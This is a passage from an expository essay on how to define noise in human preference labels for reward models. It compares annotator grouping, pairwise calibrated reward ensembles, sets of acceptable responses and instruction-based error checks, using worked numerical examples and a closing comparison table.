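With one group, the majority answers are A and higher charges, so 65 of the 200 labels (32.5%) count as noise. With two groups, the lowest possible count is 15 labels (7.5%). The developer can reach it by placing the 15 mixed annotators with either the 25 or the 60. The mixed annotators' answers on parking count as noise in the first case, and their answers on car-free streets in the second. With three groups, the noise rate is zero.

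Adding groups can also hide mistakes. If one of the 60 annotators chose B by accident, that annotator's answers would match those of the 15 mixed annotators, and with three groups the accident would look like a preference.

A similar choice arose in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), which groups annotators by how they label texts as sexist or not. For Spanish texts, a standard measure of cluster quality favoured two groups, one of which contained annotators whose rates of "yes" answers ranged from 7% to 89%. With three groups, the average gap between an annotator's rate and their group's mean fell from 0.099 to 0.059. A developer who counted that gap as noise would therefore measure 40% less noise with three groups than with two, even though the labels were the same.

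Practical limits can determine the number of groups. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree and suggests basing the number of groups partly on available computing resources. It tested only three and five groups. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, the company that deploys the robots chooses the number, because it must validate every policy. For example, US regulators require software validation and clinical evaluation for medical exoskeletons. A company facing stricter rules might use fewer groups, which would raise the measured noise even though its users had not changed.

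The form of the labels also limits how many groups a developer can find. In simulations by Li and colleagues, a mixture of Bradley–Terry models did no better than random guessing at recovering more than two groups, but using longer rankings solved this problem.

If the ten labels on car-free streets are treated as coming from a single group, all three labels for B count as noise. If the car-dependent annotator's other answers place them in a group that prefers B, their label is no longer noise. The labels from the misreader and the undecided annotator are still noise, provided that both belong to a group that prefers A. As with the villagers' false rumour, this definition does not count errors as noise when they come from a misconception that a whole group shares.

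### The shares in a population

A developer who wants to know how opinion divides can treat every label as one person's vote. An error is then a wrong estimate of the share of people who prefer each response, and no individual vote counts as wrong. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training target for a set of reward functions, called an ensemble.

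Let p be the share of the population that prefers response a to response b. Each reward function in the ensemble has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Let p̂ be the total weight of the functions that score a above b. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

the average of (p̂ − p)² over prompts and pairs of responses is at most ε.

If the ten annotators are the whole population, a calibrated ensemble puts 70% of its weight on functions that rank A higher and 30% on functions that rank B higher. None of the ten labels is noise. To use this definition, a developer needs several labels on at least some pairs, from annotators who represent the population. The developer doesn't need to know the annotators' identities.

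To preserve the 70/30 split after training, the developer trains a separate language model on each reward function. The developer can then pick a model at random for each request in proportion to the weights, show users answers from all the models, or let users choose a model.

#### How many reward functions an ensemble needs

A small ensemble can come close to the population's shares. If we draw k people at random and give each person's preferences equal weight in the ensemble, the expected squared error on a pair with share p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one ensemble of k functions must therefore have an average squared error across pairs of at most 1/(4k). Eight functions are enough for a squared error of 1/32, or a typical error of about 18 percentage points. Guaranteeing five points takes 100 functions. Many populations need fewer. If the same 30% of people disagree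 with the rest on every pair, two functions weighted 30% and 70% reproduce the shares exactly.

With m responses to a single prompt, an ensemble of m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions is always enough for perfect calibration, which is 46 functions for ten responses. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even from exact shares, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

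The reward functions in a calibrated ensemble need not correspond to real groups, because the share of people who prefer each response in separate pairs doesn't show which preferences the same people hold. A developer who lets users choose among the resulting models may offer combinations of views that few people hold.

Small panels add sampling error. If n people label each pair and a share p of the population prefers the first option, even a perfect ensemble will differ from the observed shares by an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n. This error adds the same expected amount to every ensemble's measured error, so a developer can still use the observed shares to compare ensembles.

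#### Results on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight reward models, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They fitted the first model to the vote shares and each later model to the remaining error, adjusting the weights after each addition. They tested the method on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and a dataset that used ten existing reward models in place of human annotators.

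On all four, an ensemble of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single reward function could achieve. The improvement tapered off at around six models. The models in each ensemble also ranked new responses differently, though the examples in the paper differ mainly in tone and emphasis.

The benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because the single function can only vote for one response or the other. If 70% of people prefer response A, a function that votes for A has a squared error of 0.09. An equally weighted ensemble of any function and its exact opposite predicts 50% on every pair, so its error here is 0.04. A Bradley–Terry model that predicted 70% would have no error. The results therefore support using several functions when each can only vote for one response, but they don't show that an ensemble estimates the share of people who prefer a response better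 than an ordinary reward model's probabilities do.

#### Outliers and careless labels

A calibrated ensemble can still include extreme reward functions. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each function disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and compare this with the lowest disagreement rate any function could achieve. They prove that a developer can remove functions whose rate is far above this minimum without losing much calibration.

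This works best when people mostly agree. If the best function disagrees with a random annotator 5% of the time, then in a perfectly calibrated ensemble, functions that disagree more than 55% of the time have at most a tenth of the total weight. If the same 30% of people oppose the majority on every pair, the best function disagrees 30% of the time and the minority's function disagrees 70% of the time. A cutoff at twice the minimum disagreement rate, or 60%, would remove the minority's function, and at that cutoff the theorem gives no useful limit on the damage. Removing outliers this way could bring back the problem calibration was meant to solve.

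Pairwise calibration also reproduces careless labels as if they expressed values. Halpern and colleagues aim to reproduce the observed shares "rather than denoise them". Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but a fifth of annotators click at random. B then gets 10% of the labels, and a calibrated ensemble gives 10% of its weight to reward functions that score B above A. A developer could correct the shares for a known rate of mistakes, but would need another definition of noise to measure that rate.

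### A set of acceptable responses

Some disagreements do not matter because either response would be good enough. Let S be the set of acceptable responses to a prompt. A label that prefers b to a is an error if a is in S and b is not. If both responses are in S, or neither is, the label is not an error.

If A and B are both acceptable answers about car-free streets, none of the ten labels is an error, not even the misreader's. If only A is acceptable, the three labels for B are errors, and if only B is acceptable, the seven labels for A are errors.

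Ordinary preference labels don't show which responses people find acceptable. If seven people prefer response A and three prefer response B, all ten might accept either response, or the seven might find B unacceptable and the three might find A unacceptable.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes a way to collect the missing information when people rate an AI model's output. Raters select every option they consider reasonable, so on a yes-or-no question they can select "yes", "no" or both. Forcing them to choose one option captures less information when the task leaves room for interpretation. For a pair of responses, a developer could ask annotators which ones are acceptable, as the Malaysian study did, as well as which one they prefer.

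The developer must also decide how many raters need to approve a response before it enters the set. Suppose 60% of people would accept a response, and three people chosen at random judge it. The response enters the set 94% of the time if one approval is enough, 65% of the time if it needs a majority, and 22% of the time if all three must approve. A single careless rater can admit a harmful response if one approval is enough, or exclude a good one if all three must approve.

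The definition fails when the differences between acceptable responses matter. Suppose two explanations of a tax rule are both correct, but 95% of people find one much clearer. If someone who also finds it clearer clicks on the other by accident, that click is not an error under this definition. Developers use preference labels largely to learn about such differences, so a definition that only separates acceptable from unacceptable responses can miss much of the noise.

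### The written instructions

Annotators usually work from instructions, so a label can be an error even if it matches the annotator's own preference. It is an error if it ranks one response above another that deserves a higher score under the instructions. If the instructions don't settle which response is better, neither label is an error. To identify errors this way, the developer needs the instructions and a way to check how they apply to each pair.

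In the example on car-free streets, which labels count as errors depends on the instructions. If the instructions ask annotators which response they personally prefer, the misreader made an error but the car-dependent annotator did not. If the instructions ask which response would be more helpful to the user, the car-dependent annotator may have misapplied them by considering only their own travel. Some of the seven who chose A may have made the same error.

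#### Separating errors from differences in judgement

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses written criteria to separate annotation errors from legitimate disagreement. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9. The probability that response a beats response b is the chance that a score drawn for a is higher than one drawn for b. Scores of 1 to 3 count as bad, 4 to 6 as normal and 7 to 9 as good. The researchers trained some models to put most of the probability in the range that matches a response's quality level.

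To assign these levels, the researchers had GPT-4o score each response on aspects such as truthfulness and helpfulness, then averaged the scores. For mathematics and code, they also checked responses against known answers and marked incorrect ones as bad. If the chosen response had a lower level than the rejected one, they treated the pair as an annotation error and removed it. This happened in fewer than 0.1% of samples.

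The paper treats differences in how strongly annotators prefer one response over another as legitimate. If one annotator rates the chosen response good and the rejected one normal, and another rates them good and bad, they agree on the order and neither has made an error.

The low error rate is weak evidence that annotators rarely misapply instructions. Because there are only three levels, many pairs fall within one level, where a wrong choice can't produce a contradiction. Outside mathematics and code, the check compares the preference label with GPT-4o's judgment. Some of the preference data also came from AI judges, so the rate may partly measure agreement between AI models.

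The paper's two categories also leave out the most important case, where annotators choose opposite responses. Suppose the car-dependent annotator chooses B and rates B good and A normal, which is consistent. If the dataset records A as the chosen response because the majority preferred it, this annotator's ratings put the chosen response below the rejected one and would count as an error under the rule. A developer can avoid this by comparing each person's ratings only with that person's own choice.

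The reward model can represent such a split, much as distributional preference learning can. If A always scores 6, and B has a 30% chance of scoring 9 and a 70% chance of scoring 3, then A beats B 70% of the time. But the researchers average the scores when they use the model, which gives A 6 and B 4.8. A language model trained on these averages would favour A, and the information about the minority would be lost.

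Training on quality levels helped most when someone could check how the criterion applied. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark with verifiable answers but lowered it from 91.3% to 88.9% on the more general RewardBench. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o assigned some levels incorrectly on tasks without a checkable answer. They also had six human experts assign levels to role-play dialogues, and accepted a level only if at least two agreed. Training on these levels raised a smaller model's overall score from 68.1% to 70.2%.

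#### When the instructions are the problem

If noise means departure from the annotation instructions, data can be free of noise even when the instructions are bad. Suppose the instructions say that longer answers are better. An annotator who chooses a clear, short answer over a longer one has then made an error, and a dataset in which annotators always chose the longer answer has no noise, even if those answers ramble.

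Strict instructions can also hide disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that PAL could outperform existing methods on real preference data even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same ideal point. They suggest that strict rubrics had made the labels uniform, because annotators applied the rubric instead of expressing their own preferences. A low noise rate in such data shows that annotators followed the rubric, but it is weak evidence that people like the responses that score well on it.

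### The choices that replace the true reward

Each definition requires the developer to make a choice that the preference labels can't settle. A different choice can change what counts as noise even when every annotator's opinion stays the same. For example, an estimate that 30% of people prefer B may be accurate for a city, but it is 30 percentage points too low if the model will serve the surrounding region, where 60% prefer B.

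Assuming a true reward still requires choosing who labels the data and what instructions they follow. Gao and colleagues trained a gold reward model on human labels, so its scores depended on both choices, though calling the scores the true reward made this dependence harder to see.

| Standard | Data needed | Labels for B that count as noise | Case where it fails | Choice the developer must make |
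|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's usual choice | Annotator identities and repeated questions | The misreader's and the undecided annotator's, if both usually choose A | A person repeats the same mistake | Which conditions count as equivalent |
| The preference of an inferred group | Identities and many labels per person | All three with one group; fewer if the car-dependent annotator's group prefers B | A whole group shares a misconception | How many groups to allow |
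| The shares in a population | Several labels per pair from a representative sample | None, but an estimate other than 30% for B is an error | Careless labels count as votes | Which population to represent |
| A set of acceptable responses | Judgements of whether each response is acceptable | None if both responses are acceptable; all three if only A is | One acceptable response is much better than another | Who decides what is acceptable |
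| The written instructions | The instructions and a way to check how they apply | Only the misreader's, if the instructions ask for personal preference | The instructions reward the wrong thing | Who writes the instructions |
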